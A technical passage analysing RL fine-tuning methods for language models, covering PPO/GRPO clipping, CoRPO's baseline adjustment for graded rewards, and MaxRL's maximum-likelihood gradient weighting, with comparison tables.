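When PPO and GRPO reuse a batch of rollouts for several updates, they limit how far the policy moves by clipping the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token with a positive advantage passes the upper limit, it gets no further reinforcement from that batch. Reinforcement therefore stops at about 1.2% for a token that started at 1%, and at about 60% for one that started at 50%.

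On the first update every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Later updates fail the test because clipping removes some contributions and keeps others. Training may still end at the same policy, because the ratios stay near 1 and clipping removes little at a policy where the average update is zero. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, clipped training with up to eight passes over each batch ended within 0.074 of the predicted policies, measured by the sum of the absolute differences in probability. By comparison, the policies predicted for GRPO and Team-GRPO were 0.50 to 1.10 apart. Bereket and Leskovec likewise found no systematic effect of clipping on calibration, even with a very tight limit of 0.1% on each side. Both simulations ran until the policies settled, so a fine-tuning run that stops early could still end at a different policy because of clipping.

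### Graded rewards and the sign of the advantage

A group-mean baseline can give a wrong answer a positive advantage if the other answers are worse. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions was correct, with rewards of 1 or 0.5 for right judgements and −1 or −2 for wrong ones. In one example, a wrong judgement had a reward of −1 and its group's mean was −1.125, so its advantage was +0.125. In one batch early in GRPO training, 18% of rollouts were failures with positive advantages.

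Their remedy is to raise the baseline to 0 whenever the group mean is negative, so that a failure always gets a negative advantage. They argue that this prevents training from reinforcing failures, but the guarantee holds only for individual rollouts. Suppose a policy gives two wrong answers equally often, with rewards of −1 and −2, and its only parameter is the logit of the first. With a baseline of −1.5, the average update to this logit is 0.25. With a baseline of 0, both advantages are negative, but the average update is still 0.25. Either way, the less bad failure becomes more likely because it has the higher reward. To prevent this, the designer would have to give both failures the same reward.

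CoRPO's average update is close to GRPO's if neither divides by the standard deviation. In groups of eight, CoRPO's higher baseline changes the effective gaps between rewards by at most an eighth. The two methods differ mainly in individual steps, where the higher baseline makes committal behaviour less likely.

The results fit a modest effect. The table shows the average accuracy of the trained judges.

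| Training data | Test data | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did worse on the kind of task it trained on and slightly better on the other kind. Garg and colleagues take this as evidence of better generalisation, but the last row is practically a tie, and chance variation between runs could explain the other differences.

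### Changing the objective on purpose

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the objective deliberately and treats variance as a separate problem. Its method, MaxRL, aims to maximise $\log p$ instead of $p$, which multiplies each prompt's gradient by $1/p$. The basic estimator averages the log-probability gradients of the successful rollouts only. With $N$ rollouts, its average is

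$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p .$$

One rollout gives the ordinary policy gradient. More rollouts bring the multiplier closer to $1/p$, which changes the objective, whereas in RLOO they only reduce the noise.

MaxRL's estimator divides by the number of successes, which depends on every rollout, so the usual baseline argument does not apply. MaxRL instead subtracts the average log-probability gradient of all $N$ rollouts, a control variate with mean zero. But the code skips groups with no successes, where the control variate is generally not zero, and this replaces $N$ with $N-1$ in the formula for the objective. The change is small with 16 rollouts, but with two it reduces MaxRL to the ordinary policy gradient.

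The table compares the multipliers, including this change.

| Method | $p=0.05$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| MaxRL, 16 rollouts | 10.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Exact maximum likelihood | 20 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

GRPO gives extra weight to both very hard and very easy prompts, while MaxRL gives it mainly to hard ones.

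When a small model was trained to solve mazes, RLOO with 128 rollouts per prompt did worse than MaxRL with four. Lower variance is unlikely to explain MaxRL's lead, because RLOO had far more samples to average over. In mathematics tests with two larger models, the models trained with MaxRL were more likely to find a correct answer in many attempts than both the GRPO-trained and untrained models in seven of eight settings.

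MaxRL requires pass/fail rewards, and its weighting makes most sense when every prompt has a correct answer. When the reward is human approval, a contested question may have no answer that more than 10% of annotators would approve. MaxRL with 16 rollouts would then keep multiplying that question's gradient by about 8, however good the policy becomes.
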